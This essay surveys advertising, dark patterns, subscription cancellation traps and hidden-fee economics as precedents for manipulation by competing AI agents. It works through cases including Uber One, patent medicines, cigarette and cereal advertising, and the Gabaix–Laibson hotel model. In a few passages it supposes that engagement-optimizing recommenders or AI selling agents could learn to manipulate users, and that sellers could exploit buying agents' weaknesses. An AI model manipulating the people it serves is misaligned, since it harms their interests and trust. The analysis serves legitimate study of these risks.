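# Advertising, dark patterns and engagement feeds as precedents for manipulation by competing AI agents

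## What it means for competition to reward manipulation

Competing firms win customers by offering something better or cheaper than their rivals. They can also profit from customers' mistakes, for example by adding a charge that nobody notices, hurrying a decision, or designing a feed that holds attention after the viewer would like to stop. Firms in advertising, subscription sales and online media have long done both. AI systems that talk to customers, sell, buy and negotiate now compete in some of the same markets, and these older cases supply much of the evidence about how competition might affect them.

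Uber One, a $9.99-a-month membership that gives discounts on rides and food deliveries, is a current example. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sued Uber over it in April 2025. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), a customer could join by pressing a single button labelled "Try for free", because Uber already had the card details from earlier rides. Cancelling took at least 12 actions on 7 screens, with no mention of cancellation before the fourth. In the 48 hours before a billing date, it could take 32 actions on 23 screens, followed by a wait for customer service. When it announced the suit, the FTC (2025) said Uber could ask customers who were trying to cancel for a reason, urge them to pause their membership and then make them an offer to stay.

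Uber denies these allegations and told reporters that most cancellations take 20 seconds or less. PYMNTS reported that Uber also said the sign-up screens explained the 48-hour rule, which applied until December 2024. In April 2026, a judge let most of the case proceed, and Levine (2026), in *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups*, gives 2027 as the trial year.

*The FTC’s Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers* (2026), a commentary from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, treats Uber One's growth from 6 million members in December 2021 to 50 million in March 2026 as a sign that customers like the product. They may like it, but a membership total also rises when people fail to cancel or don't notice that they are being charged. The FTC quotes customers who found the charge on their statements after 8, 15 or 16 months. If managers and investors judge a service by such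 totals, a firm that traps people may look as successful as one that pleases them, and its rivals have to respond to it either way. The question is under what conditions competition rewards the trap, and when it punishes it instead.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or blind spots, so that they choose what they would reject on clear reflection. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family has trouble with cases that another can explain. For example, the trickery account covers Iago's lies to Othello but not a teenager who nags for a phone. Robert Noggle has tried to combine the trickery and pressure accounts by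 saying that both kinds of influence induce a mistake, and the definition above is close to that idea.

It leaves out one requirement that many writers want, which is that the influence be hidden. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and does not accept it is being coerced, so that only covert influence is left for manipulation. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to fit into that scheme, since the target usually knows what is going on. So is a long cancellation process: the subscriber sees every screen. (There is a wrinkle here. A subscriber who compares half an hour of tapping with $9.99 and gives up may be making no mistake at that moment. The mistake came earlier, at sign-up, when "cancel anytime" led them to ignore the cost of leaving.)

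Rational persuasion works through reasons that the other person can check. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that it succeeds only if the evidence withstands that person's scrutiny. For example, a company might add up a rider's last twelve receipts and show that membership would have saved $60 after the fee. Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, as when a shop advertises a closing-down sale with no plan to close. Both groups of researchers class deception as a special case of manipulation. Coercion takes away the victim's acceptable alternatives but leaves their judgement intact, as when a photo-storage company threatens to delete a family's archive unless they accept double the price.

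Manipulation doesn't require a lie or a threat. For example, some websites label the button for declining an offer with something like "No thanks, I prefer paying full price". The label doesn't make anyone believe something false. When it works, it's because people dislike pressing a button that makes them look foolish.

Lawyers may draw these lines differently. In *Manipulation by Design*, Trzaskowski (2024) treats both deception and coercion as manipulation and reserves "persuasion" for lawful influence. Trzaskowski concedes that the boundary between manipulation and persuasion is normative and not always easy to find.

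The same true notice can inform one buyer and manipulate another. Suppose a shoe shop's page accurately says "only two left". A buyer who has already decided would want to know this, but people also value things more when they are running out, which is why, as Trzaskowski notes, scarcity is a classic tool of advertisers. A true statement can also suggest a false one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to keep someone off a plane and tells them about recent, real crashes. The shop's notice would be similarly misleading if the shop restocked every morning. But suppose no more shoes are coming. One buyer had made up her mind and hurries to pay. Another feels the same hurry and buys a pair that he would have passed over after an evening's thought. By the definition above, the notice informs her and manipulates him. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to know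 what each buyer would have chosen on clear reflection, which can't be learned from the notice's wording or the shop's sales records.

### Terms for the online cases

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they did not intend. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, though some writers prefer "deceptive pattern". The review *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) counted 19 definitions in academic papers, laws and official reports, and eight of the definitions include the designer's intent. The definition used here leaves intent out, for reasons given under the last of the three routes below.

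A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts in a feed or products on a shop's front page. Engagement is measured use of a service, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. Engagement optimization means choosing content, design or an AI model's behaviour because someone predicts or finds that it increases engagement. The usual method is the A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of a page or product to random groups of users and keeps the version that scores best on a chosen measure.

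That measure is nearly always a proxy, an easily recorded quantity that the firm optimizes in place of what it really wants. Time spent on a video service, for example, is a proxy for how much people value the videos.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. A selling agent acts for a business in its dealings with customers, suppliers or rivals. A buying agent searches, compares, purchases or cancels for a user.

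### Four conditions

The ordinary case for markets assumes that people choose on good information and that their choices reveal what they prefer. If so, a firm that wins more customers has served people better, and competition spreads whatever it did. Legal scholars speak of a "behavioural market failure" when demand reflects people's errors instead, a term Trzaskowski takes from the work of Oren Bar-Gill. Competition then spreads the errors' causes too, provided that four things are true together:

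1. Users have an exploitable weakness.
2. Exploiting it raises what the firm measures.
3. Users do not trace the harm or leave.
4. Rivals copy the practice or lose business.

Without a weakness to exploit, the practice takes effort and earns nothing. The weakness can be as ordinary as forgetting a date, tiring by the ninth screen, or overlooking a $9.99 charge on a bank statement. A subscriber who pays with a card number that expires with the free trial can forget to cancel without being charged. The practice is profitable if the firm gains more from forgetful subscribers than it loses from the subscribers it annoys.

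Whether the firm notices a gain depends on what it counts. Managers who pay their growth team by sign-ups will see the one-button trial as a success, while managers who count refunds, support calls and members who are still glad of the service a year later may see it as a failure. If the firm's chosen measure does not rise, nobody at the firm has a reason to build anything around customers' forgetfulness, even though customers are as forgetful as before.

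Customers usually discipline bad sellers by noticing harm and going elsewhere. A restaurant that makes its diners ill loses them and must rely on people who have not heard about it. But a seller is protected if customers either don't notice the harm or can't easily leave. Someone may never realize that a trial they started in spring is now taking money from their bank account, and even someone who does may have to go through 23 screens to cancel.

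Even a monopolist can profit from manipulation, so competition is a cause of it only when the firms that abstain fall behind. Suppose two companies sell the same membership for $10 a month. At the honest company, customers leave in the month they stop wanting it. At the other, obstacles to cancelling keep the average customer paying for three more months, during which they order nothing and cost the company almost nothing. Each new member is therefore worth about $30 more to the second company, which can spend that money on a longer free trial or more advertising. The honest company must match the offer out of its own margin, copy the obstacles, or convince people that an easy exit is worth $30. Neither company necessarily earns unusual profits, since the extra $30 may all be spent on attracting new members.

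The result depends on customers not expecting those three months, an assumption economists have since put into formal models. Customers who did expect them would mentally add $30 to the price. The honest company could then win its rival's members by advertising one-tap cancellation, and competition would expose the practice instead of rewarding it.

There is little evidence on this last condition for Uber One. ITIF points out that Lyft, Uber's main competitor, sells a subscription with similar benefits, and cites this as a sign of healthy rivalry. But the similar benefits do not show whether Lyft's subscription has similar obstacles to leaving, or whether either firm would lose business by removing them.

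### Three routes to the same result

The most familiar route to manipulation is deliberate design. Someone at a firm knows that people forget, get tired or dislike looking foolish, and designs a page to exploit that. Carroll and colleagues write that designers generally craft deceptive patterns by hand, with users' cognitive biases in mind. The FTC, for example, accused Amazon of knowingly making Prime harder to cancel.

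Copying requires much less knowledge. A designer with a deadline looks at how the market leader handles cancellation, assumes the leader has good reasons, and builds something similar. If the leader succeeded partly by trapping customers, her design may trap them too, even though she thought she was following standard practice. Exploitative designs can also become more common without imitation, if firms that stumble on them grow while other firms shrink.

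On the remaining route, automatic optimization, the exploitation may be nobody's idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps those that raise some target, such as purchases or continued use. Such an algorithm could well settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them. To see why, write the measured gain from each variant as

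M = V + X

where V is the part that comes from giving users something they value and X is the part that comes from exploiting them. An A/B test reports M. Keeping the highest scorer, round after round, favours whichever part varies more among the candidates. In a product whose designers have already made the obvious improvements, V may hardly differ from one variant to the next, while a new default or a moved button still shifts X a good deal. The winners then come mostly from X. (Real effects do not always split so neatly, but the problem does not depend on a clean split.) This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it.

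Machine learning automates the search further. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that maximizes engagement, which might steer people into a long video series because those who have watched six episodes feel that they ought to finish. They note that an incentive to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation, since a system with too little data or training may never learn how. They add that the time horizon matters, because a system cannot make a user addicted in one step but might if it optimizes over many.

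The reason for defining manipulation and dark patterns without reference to intent is that the user loses the same money or time by any of these routes. Intent still matters for blame, and sometimes for penalties. ITIF stresses that to collect civil penalties from Uber, the FTC must show that the company had actual or fairly implied knowledge that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques even where nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

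The remedies also differ. A court order can stop a design that someone chose, and a rule that binds every firm removes the competitive disadvantage of not manipulating users. Both are less effective when manipulative designs emerge from repeated testing against a metric. If a regulator bans one button, later tests will select for other designs that raise the same metric, until the firm chooses a different one.

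### What a precedent can establish

Arguing from precedent means identifying a mechanism that operated in one setting and checking whether its conditions hold in another. Past cases can show that competition has rewarded manipulation at least sometimes, how it did so, and what ended it. The cases where it ended are especially useful. A practice that was profitable for years and then collapsed once customers could compare exit terms is better evidence for the third condition than another example of a profitable practice.

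Such cases can't show how common manipulation is, however many are collected. Lawsuits are a skewed sample because the FTC sues when it has reason to believe a firm is breaking the law, and a company with a plain cancel button gives it no such reason. Complaints alone would therefore make subscription traps seem more common than they are. A proper survey would give a better estimate, but only for the firms surveyed, under the laws that applied to them, and for human customers using screens.

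Manipulation could become more or less profitable when the customer is an AI agent instead of a person. A buying agent does not get tired of clicking through screens, so a cancellation process long enough to make people give up might not work on it. But the agent could have weaknesses that people don't, and sellers would have a strong incentive to find them. Its owner might see only a receipt and not the pages on which the agent based its choice, which would make the cause of a bad purchase harder to trace than it is today.

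## Printed and broadcast advertising, 1900 to 1999

At the start of the twentieth century, makers of patent medicines advertised heavily in American newspapers. Few of these medicines had a patent; the name covered any remedy that a firm made to its own recipe and sold directly to the public. Adams (1905), in *The Great American Fraud*, a series in *Collier's Weekly*, put that year's sales at about $75 million. The makers of Liquozone claimed it cured 37 diseases. During an epidemic scare in New York, the makers of Pond's Extract ran advertisements headed "Meningitis", though their product was witch hazel, which does nothing for the disease. Adams also described alcohol in "tonics" that temperance supporters endorsed, opium in syrups for babies and cocaine in powders for catarrh.

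A buyer could take such a medicine for weeks without learning whether it worked, and the experience often helped the seller. Most sick people get better anyway, as Adams pointed out. If 100 people take a worthless syrup for a cold and 97 recover, the maker has 97 customers who may sincerely believe in it, and can print the grateful letters that some of them write. Customers who die can't complain, and their families can't show that the syrup was to blame. Alcohol and opium also made people feel better quickly, whatever their later effects.

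Not every seller was necessarily a cheat. *A Normal Market* (Leeson, 2022) examines 720 newspaper advertisements for English patent medicines from 1769 to 1822, along with the ingredients of more than 180 medicines, and finds that both the recipes and the claims resembled those of doctors at the time. Buyers, sellers and doctors shared false beliefs, so Leeson concludes that the market reflected error rather than deception. This is a fair argument against calling the trade manipulation, since clear reflection would not have protected a buyer whose doctor believed the same thing. The argument is harder to apply to America in 1905, when chemists could already detect the cocaine in a catarrh powder and manufacturers were fighting laws that would have required them to list it on the label. In a case over a remedy called Robusto, the Post Office had found that the advertiser knew he was deceiving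 people.

Newspapers could have warned their readers, but they depended on the advertising. F. J. Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure, had advertising contracts with a clause, printed in red, that cancelled them if a hostile law passed. He boasted to his trade association about using the clause when an Illinois legislator threatened him with such a law. He said he wrote to about forty papers asking them to look at their contracts, and every one ran an article the next week. Many other large firms adopted the clause.

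Businesses that turned against patent medicines gained little by it. The *Pittsburg Gazette* stopped accepting advertisements for them, but resumed when the public did not support the change. In Chicago, the Economical Drug Company put up a sign calling the medicines worthless, and its salesmen told customers who asked for them that they were wasting their money. Patent medicines still made up a third of its business. Adams treats this as a failure, but he puts the share at about two thirds in the average small store, so the warnings may have had some effect, though a cut-rate store may also have had a different trade to begin with. The company advised customers to see a doctor instead, so it had little to gain from those who believed it.

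### What the labelling laws changed

The U.S. Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it a crime to sell adulterated or misbranded medicines in interstate trade. Labels had to state how much alcohol, opium, morphine, cocaine, heroin, cannabis, chloroform and certain other drugs a medicine contained. Manufacturers did not have to show that a medicine worked or was safe. According to the National Library of Medicine, they could still sell opium syrups for babies if they declared the narcotic and the dose. A separate narcotics law made this illegal in 1914.

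Sellers expected even disclosure to hurt them. When North Dakota passed a labelling law shortly before the federal one, their trade association resolved that members would stop selling in the state.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), which concerned bottles whose labels promised a cure for cancer, the U.S. Supreme Court held that "misbranded" in the federal Act referred to false statements about what a medicine was, possibly including its strength and purity, and not to statements about what it could cure. Congress responded in 1912 with an amendment against false and fraudulent curative claims, which Justice Hughes (1915) upheld for the Court in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States*. But the amendment required the government to prove that a seller meant to deceive, so it did not cover sellers who believed in their useless remedies, as Leeson thinks the English sellers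 did.

Two laws passed in 1938 went further. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act removed the need to prove intent and made manufacturers show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The Wheeler-Lea Amendment dealt with advertising. The FTC economist John Calfee explains in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985) that before the amendment, the FTC's formal powers covered practices that injured competitors, and it usually brought cases over deceptive advertising by finding that competitors had suffered too. That test works badly in a trade where every seller exaggerates, because there is no honest competitor to injure.

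These laws had an uncertain effect on what people bought. AIHP's *A Brief History of Drug Advertising and Regulation*, by historians of pharmacy, describes a gradual decline in patent medicines after 1906 and attributes it to a political and moral backlash. The backlash included press exposés and a campaign by doctors, so the decline can't be credited to labels alone. Some sellers even used the Act to promote their products. One advertisement claimed that Dr. J. O. Lambert's Syrup of Pine Tar was "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act".

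### When reputation keeps sellers honest

Economists had reasons to think most markets did better than this. In papers of 1970 and 1974, Phillip Nelson distinguished products by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can check the qualities of a "search good", such as the cut of a coat, before paying. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Advertising as Information* notes that buyers and sellers of search goods have access to the same information, though buyers may have to work to get it. The qualities of an "experience good", such as the taste of tinned soup, appear only in use. Nelson argued that advertising can help even here. A company with good soup gets repeat business from each first purchase, so it can afford to spend more on persuading people to try it.

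Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 how repeat custom could keep a seller honest without any help from the law. Suppose a product sells at price *p*. A good version costs *g* to make, and a bad version, which looks the same until someone uses it, costs *b*. A seller who cheats saves *g* − *b* on that sale and then loses the customer. An honest seller earns *p* − *g* in every later period, which at an interest rate of *r* per period is worth (*p* − *g*)/*r* today. Honesty therefore pays if

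(*p* − *g*)/*r* ≥ *g* − *b*

The price has to be above cost so that a seller who cheats has future profit to lose, but the margin can be small. If a good bottle costs 50 cents to make, a worthless one costs 10 cents, customers buy monthly and the interest rate is 1% a month, a profit of 0.4 cents a bottle is enough.

All this assumes that cheated customers notice. If they find out only with probability *d*, the left-hand side becomes *d*(*p* − *g*)/*r*. If *d* is 0.01, the necessary profit rises from 0.4 cents a bottle to 40 cents, and if *d* is zero, no profit is large enough. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers must take on trust even after using them. A cold cure is one example, and a cigarette is another as far as its safety goes, since a cancer may take decades to appear.

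### Cigarette makers against one another

Even when buyers cannot judge a product for themselves, a rival may warn them about it. Calfee argues that this happened in the American cigarette market of the early 1950s. Studies published in 1950 and 1952 found that lung cancer patients were disproportionately smokers, and in 1953 researchers used tar from cigarette smoke to cause cancer in laboratory animals. As a group, the six big manufacturers were best off keeping quiet about these findings. But each of them could also remind smokers of their fears and offer a less frightening brand. Suppose such a campaign reduces the industry's total sales by 100 packs. A company with 6% of the market loses about 6 of those packs, so its sales rise if it takes more than 6 from its rivals, while a company with 30% would have to take more than 30.

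The fear advertising fits this account well. American Tobacco and Reynolds, which together had 59% of the market in 1952, did not use it. Lorillard, with 6%, promised "real health protection" from its new Kent filter and showed television viewers the dark residue that smoke left behind. Philip Morris, with 9%, said its brand "Takes the Fear Out of Smoking", then tried a milder message, but returned to fear after sales faltered. Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954, a steeper fall than during the anti-smoking television campaigns of the late 1960s. Brown and Williamson, which depended most on filters, was the only one of the six companies to sell more in 1954.

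The news about cancer would have reduced sales even without the advertising, so it is hard to estimate how much the advertising contributed to the drop. Calfee notes that more thorough reports in 1957 and in 1962–64 apparently had much weaker effects. That is some evidence that the advertising had a strong effect, but people may react most strongly to a danger when they first hear of it.

Calfee gives the FTC much of the responsibility for ending the episode. In September 1954 the FTC told manufacturers that it would require scientific proof for health claims. Almost all the advertising already complied when it published its rules a year later. *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, a later study of documents and advertisements from the period, concludes that the companies colluded to stop. Calfee's account gives this some support, since *Business Week* reported a decline in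 fear advertising in June 1954, three months before the FTC's notice. If so, six companies agreed to end the competition that had informed smokers.

It revived in a different form in 1957, when manufacturers began to advertise their tar and nicotine figures. Calfee reports that the average tar and nicotine content of the cigarettes people bought fell by more than a third in three years, until the FTC arranged an industry-wide agreement against such advertising in 1960. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7*, the FTC later allowed companies to publish figures from a standard machine test if they made no claim about health. But the figures were only a proxy for what smokers inhaled, because smokers, unlike the machine, can make up for getting less nicotine from each puff by taking deeper puffs, or more of them.

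Competition also failed to make the companies disclose what they had learned in private. Calfee notes that they had supported research on smoking and health for years and kept it secret. Each feared that if it mentioned lung cancer, the public would connect the disease with its brand. Their advertisements did convey that smoking was dangerous, but only to sell another cigarette. Smokers who switched to Kent instead of quitting had learned of a real risk, but the cigarette they bought to avoid it may not have reduced it. *Taking Ad-Vantage of Lax Advertising Regulation in the USA and Canada*, which draws on internal company documents, describes how manufacturers continued to market such products to reassure smokers who worried about their health.

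The bluntest warning about cigarettes came from candy makers, who lost nothing when a smoker quit. In the 1920s, Lucky Strike's advertisements urged people to "reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet", and candy makers answered that cigarettes would "poison with nicotine every organ of your body".

### Fibre claims for breakfast cereal

Cereal advertising is a better example of competition informing buyers. In the mid-1970s, research began to suggest that people who ate more insoluble fibre might be less likely to get colon cancer. Federal policy barred food companies from making health claims on packages, but in October 1984 Kellogg made one anyway, citing the National Cancer Institute in a campaign for All-Bran. Other companies followed. *Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling* (Ippolito and Mathios, 1989) compares the years when only government and general sources carried the message with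 the years when advertisers carried it too.

Ippolito and Mathios averaged the fibre content of cereals, weighting each brand by its market share. There was no shift towards fibre from 1978 to 1984, but from 1985 to 1987 the average rose by 7% (from 1.64 to 1.75 grams per ounce, according to a summary by the US Department of Agriculture). They estimate that about 2 million more households were eating high-fibre cereals as a result. Cereals launched in those three years had 2.59 grams per ounce, compared with 1.56 for the cereals on sale in 1984.

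Ippolito and Mathios also compared surveys of what women ate in the spring of 1985, early in the campaign, and a year later. The largest gains were among groups that had eaten little fibre before.

| Women surveyed | Ate cereal with over 2 g of fibre per ounce, 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Non-smokers | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Non-white | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| White | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| No male head of household | 3.1% | 4.6% |
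| Male head of household | 6.6% | 7.3% |

The rise of a tenth of a gram per ounce was small, and other publicity about fibre may account for part of it. Still, six years of official information had not moved the average at all. Companies also did not use fibre to distract people from worse ingredients, as critics of health claims had feared they would; the sodium in high-fibre cereals fell over the decade. By 1988, nearly every cereal with more than a trace of fibre gave the amount on its label, although no rule required it. Of the 58 cereals, 23 left it off, and 21 of those had no significant fibre, so a shopper could have guessed what a missing figure meant.

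People who eat All-Bran can't tell whether it has prevented a cancer, so they have to take the health benefit on trust, just as smokers had to trust that a cigarette filter was safe. But Kellogg could cite the National Cancer Institute on the link between fibre and lower cancer risk, and any rival could measure the fibre in the box. Kellogg also wanted its customers to act on the information, because those who did bought more All-Bran.

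### Does competition compel manipulation?

In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that competition generally pushes companies toward manipulation. They start from psychological research showing that people's errors are systematic and therefore predictable. Sellers control much of the setting in which people choose, including the wording, the packaging and the price shoppers see first. A buyer who underestimates a product's dangers will pay more for it, so companies that encourage this error earn more, and companies that abstain fall behind. Hanson and Kysar conclude that manipulation is "an inevitable result of the competitive market".

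The companies do not need to know any psychology. Milton Friedman had defended economists' view of firms as rational by arguing that surviving firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximize profit. Hanson and Kysar use the same reasoning to argue that surviving firms will behave as if they had studied the research on human error, even if they found their methods by accident.

Hanson and Kysar use the same reasoning against critics of that research. Some critics objected that psychologists collect striking mistakes and ignore the many decisions people get right. Hanson and Kysar reply that a seller needs only the mistakes, as when a car dealer adds an overpriced stereo to a purchase so large that the buyer hardly notices the added price. Other critics complained that laboratory experiments are artificial. Hanson and Kysar answer that a shop is artificial too, and that its designers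 have stronger financial reasons than researchers to make their experiments work. They also argue that it doesn't matter if some errors make people too fearful of a product, because manufacturers will pick the errors that help sales.

Hanson and Kysar's evidence is weaker than their theory, and they admit that much of it is anecdotal. They report, for example, that the maker of Campbell's Soup found that shelving the cans out of alphabetical order raised sales by 6%. In a companion article, they say the cigarette industry has depended on market manipulation more than any other. They favour enterprise liability, under which manufacturers pay for the injuries their products cause, even when the manufacturers are not at fault. A company could still hide a danger from its customers, but it would have to compensate those who were hurt.

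The word "inevitable" is too strong. When an error loses buyers money or harms their health, a rival can point it out and offer something better. If that is profitable, Friedman's argument applies to companies that correct errors as well as to those that exploit them. Hanson and Kysar do expect manufacturers to reassure people who overestimate a danger, but Lorillard won customers by frightening people who had underestimated one. Hanson and Kysar treat manufacturers as one side and consumers as the other, but Lorillard was also competing with American Tobacco.

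Whether a seller profits from correcting customers' errors depends largely on what the customers do afterwards. Kellogg's customers bought more bran, while the Chicago druggist's customers went to a doctor if they took his advice. Economists later studied this question in formal models of hidden fees.

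## Hidden fees and the economics of exploited buyers, 1999 to 2017

Printer makers advertise cheap printers and earn their money on ink. In the early 2000s, the cartridges an ink-jet printer used over its life cost about ten times as much as the printer, but only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) reports these figures. On Hewlett-Packard's website, it adds, the cost of printing was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other fact about the printer. The paper calls a charge shrouded if the seller hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing.

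Some economists had argued that competition would end such fees. Much of the argument arose from a lawsuit in which independent repair companies accused Kodak of monopolizing the servicing of its own equipment. Kodak replied that this made no economic sense, since customers would buy other equipment if servicing was expensive. According to *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to presume that this was true of every market and preferred to look at the facts of each case.

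The economist Carl Shapiro defended a stronger version of Kodak's reasoning in 1995, in a passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote. If every manufacturer sold its machines below cost and made up the difference by overcharging for servicing, customers would buy less servicing than they would at a fair price, which is a waste. One manufacturer could then raise the price of its machines, cut the price of servicing, and tell buyers that the total was no higher than anyone else's. Buyers would get more for their money, and the manufacturer could keep part of the saving as profit.

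If all buyers were fully rational, hiding a fee would be pointless anyway. They would assume the worst about a missing price, just as a shopper could guess what a missing fibre figure meant on a cereal box, and any seller with a better price would publish it. Gabaix and Laibson ask what happens when some buyers are naive, meaning that they don't take a hidden cost into account when choosing. (Economists also call such buyers myopic.)

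### The honest hotel

Their main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls or room service when they book, but each ends up spending $20 on them. They assume for simplicity that these extras cost Hilton nothing to provide. Because guests compare only the advertised prices, competition pushes the price of the room down to $80, where Hilton just covers its costs.

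A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room, includes the extras, and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton's charges. Contrary to Shapiro's reasoning, Transparent does not do well, because a guest who has seen the warning can book Hilton's $80 room, bring a mobile phone, and take a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If these precautions cost her $10 in money and trouble, her stay at Hilton costs $90 in all. She has no reason to pay Transparent $100, and Transparent would lose money if it matched the $90.

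Hilton therefore loses $20 on every guest who learns from the advertisements, and Transparent gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". A customer who learns about a hidden charge becomes less profitable to every firm, including the one that taught her, so neither chain has an incentive to teach her even if advertising is free. Hilton would like to turn informed guests away, but it can't identify them when they book.

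Kellogg's cereal buyers rewarded the firm that informed them, but informed hotel guests go to the hotel with the highest hidden charges, because its rooms are cheapest. Gabaix and Laibson see the same pattern in banking, where an informed customer can collect a $50 gift for opening an account and then avoid many of the fees that pay for it. Chase offered credit-card customers a 0% rate on debts they transferred from other cards, but applied their payments to the transferred debt first, while new purchases built up interest. A customer who understood this could transfer a debt and never buy anything with the card.

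### How many naive buyers it takes

In the general model, α is the share of guests who are naive, *e* is the cost to an informed guest of avoiding the extras, and *p̄* is the most a hotel can charge for them. The law may set this maximum, or guests may complain or find a last-minute way out if the charge goes higher. *p̄* is larger than *e* because avoiding the extras is cheaper with some planning than at the last minute. Informed guests who can't see a hotel's fee assume, correctly, that it is *p̄*.

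A hotel that hides its fee collects *p̄* from naive guests and nothing from informed ones, which averages α*p̄* per guest. Competition takes this amount off the price of the room, so a room that costs $100 to supply sells for 100 − α*p̄*. An informed guest's stay, including the cost of avoiding the extras, then costs her

100 − α*p̄* + *e*

An honest hotel needs $100 to break even, so it can win her only if this total is above $100. It is below $100, and hiding survives, when α*p̄* is greater than *e*, or

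α > *e*/*p̄*

In the Hilton example, *e* is $10 and *p̄* is $20, so more than half of the guests must be naive. Sarver's lecture slides, *Shrouded Attributes* (2024), work through the cases where 75% and 25% of guests are naive. The other rows below use the same arithmetic.

| Naive share | Advertised room price | Cost to a naive guest | Cost to an informed guest | Can a $100 honest hotel win informed guests? |
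|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | No |
| 75% | $85 | $105 | $95 | No |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | Borderline |
| 25% | $95 | $115 | $105 | Yes |

When only 25% of guests are naive, a hotel could offer a $95 room with a published $9 fee. Informed guests would prefer this to staying elsewhere and spending $10 to avoid the extras, and the hotel would earn $4 on each of them. Its rivals would have to follow, and the market would settle at a $90 room with a published $10 fee that everyone pays.

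Under the formula, if avoiding the extras becomes cheaper, *e* falls and hotels can keep hiding fees with a smaller share of naive guests. If *e* drops from $10 to $4, the threshold drops from 50% to 20%. A tool that helps people avoid fees could therefore help hotels keep hiding them, unless it also informs guests who would otherwise be naive. This complicates predictions about AI agents that shop for people. Researchers have since tested such agents in simulated markets with hidden fees.

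Even above the threshold, the model can also have a stable outcome in which every hotel publishes its fees, provided advertising reaches enough naive guests. But the model shows that competition alone may not move a market from hiding fees to publishing them.

### Who pays for whom

In the 75% case, three out of four guests are naive. If all hotels published their fees, each guest would pay $100. With hidden fees, the naive guests pay $105 each, and their combined extra $15 lowers the informed guest's room price to $85. She uses up $10 of that discount avoiding extras that cost the hotel nothing to provide, so the $10 is wasted and she is only $5 better off.

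Hilton breaks even in this scenario, so an investigator who checked for unusual profits as a sign of exploitation would find none. Competition has passed the fee income on to guests through cheaper rooms, but not to the guests who paid the fees.

When all the guests are naive, each pays exactly what the stay cost to supply. They were misled, but they lose nothing if they would have come for $100 anyway. Naive guests begin to lose money when some of the others are informed, and they lose more as the informed share grows, until hotels stop hiding the extras. Sarver points out that educating a few guests can make the market less efficient, since more people then make the effort to avoid the extras. He also cites the economist Botond Kőszegi's observation that people don't think of themselves as naive, so they all believe they benefit from the subsidy. This might explain why customers don't object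 more.

### How a fee ages

A guest who has paid $20 for parking once may remember it next time. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to customers who meet the same fee on several occasions. Suppose there are *n* occasions, and a naive customer pays on the first *m* before learning to avoid the fee. Firms now collect less from each naive customer, and the condition for hiding becomes

α > (*e*/*p̄*) × (*n*/*m*)

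With ten occasions and the hotel's figures, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5% if customers learn after eight payments. If they learn after five, it rises to 100%, so even a market of only naive customers would not meet the condition.

Some evidence suggests that customers learn to avoid fees. Gabaix and Laibson cite 2005 work by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, who found that bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they have had their accounts. But people forget, especially when a fee is small, and new customers keep arriving. Firms also invent new fees. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that each fee starts out hidden and expensive, then becomes better known and cheaper. Customers could therefore learn to avoid every fee they have met and still pay new hidden ones.

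### Bad products and better alternatives

Hilton could pass on its fee income because it was free to cut room prices. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets where firms can keep the profit from hidden charges because the visible price can't fall far enough to pass it on. A credit-card company that paid people to take its card, for example, would attract some who took the money and then used another card. Heidhues and colleagues also interpret a 1940 U.S. law as barring mutual funds from offering discounts to new investors. Many of the online services that compete for attention are free to use, so they have little room to cut prices either.

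To see how this works, suppose a bank account costs $60 a year to run, has no visible price, and brings in $100 in hidden charges that customers can't avoid. The bank earns $40 on each customer. A bank that exposed the charges could win the whole market, but informed customers will pay no more than the account is worth to them. If it is worth $70, the honest bank earns $10 per customer. A bank with a share *s* of the market therefore keeps quiet if

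*s* × $40 ≥ $10

With two equal banks, the left-hand side is $20, so neither exposes the other. With five, it is $8, so any of them would gain by exposing the others. In this example, having more rivals makes the banks more honest, as defenders of competition expect.

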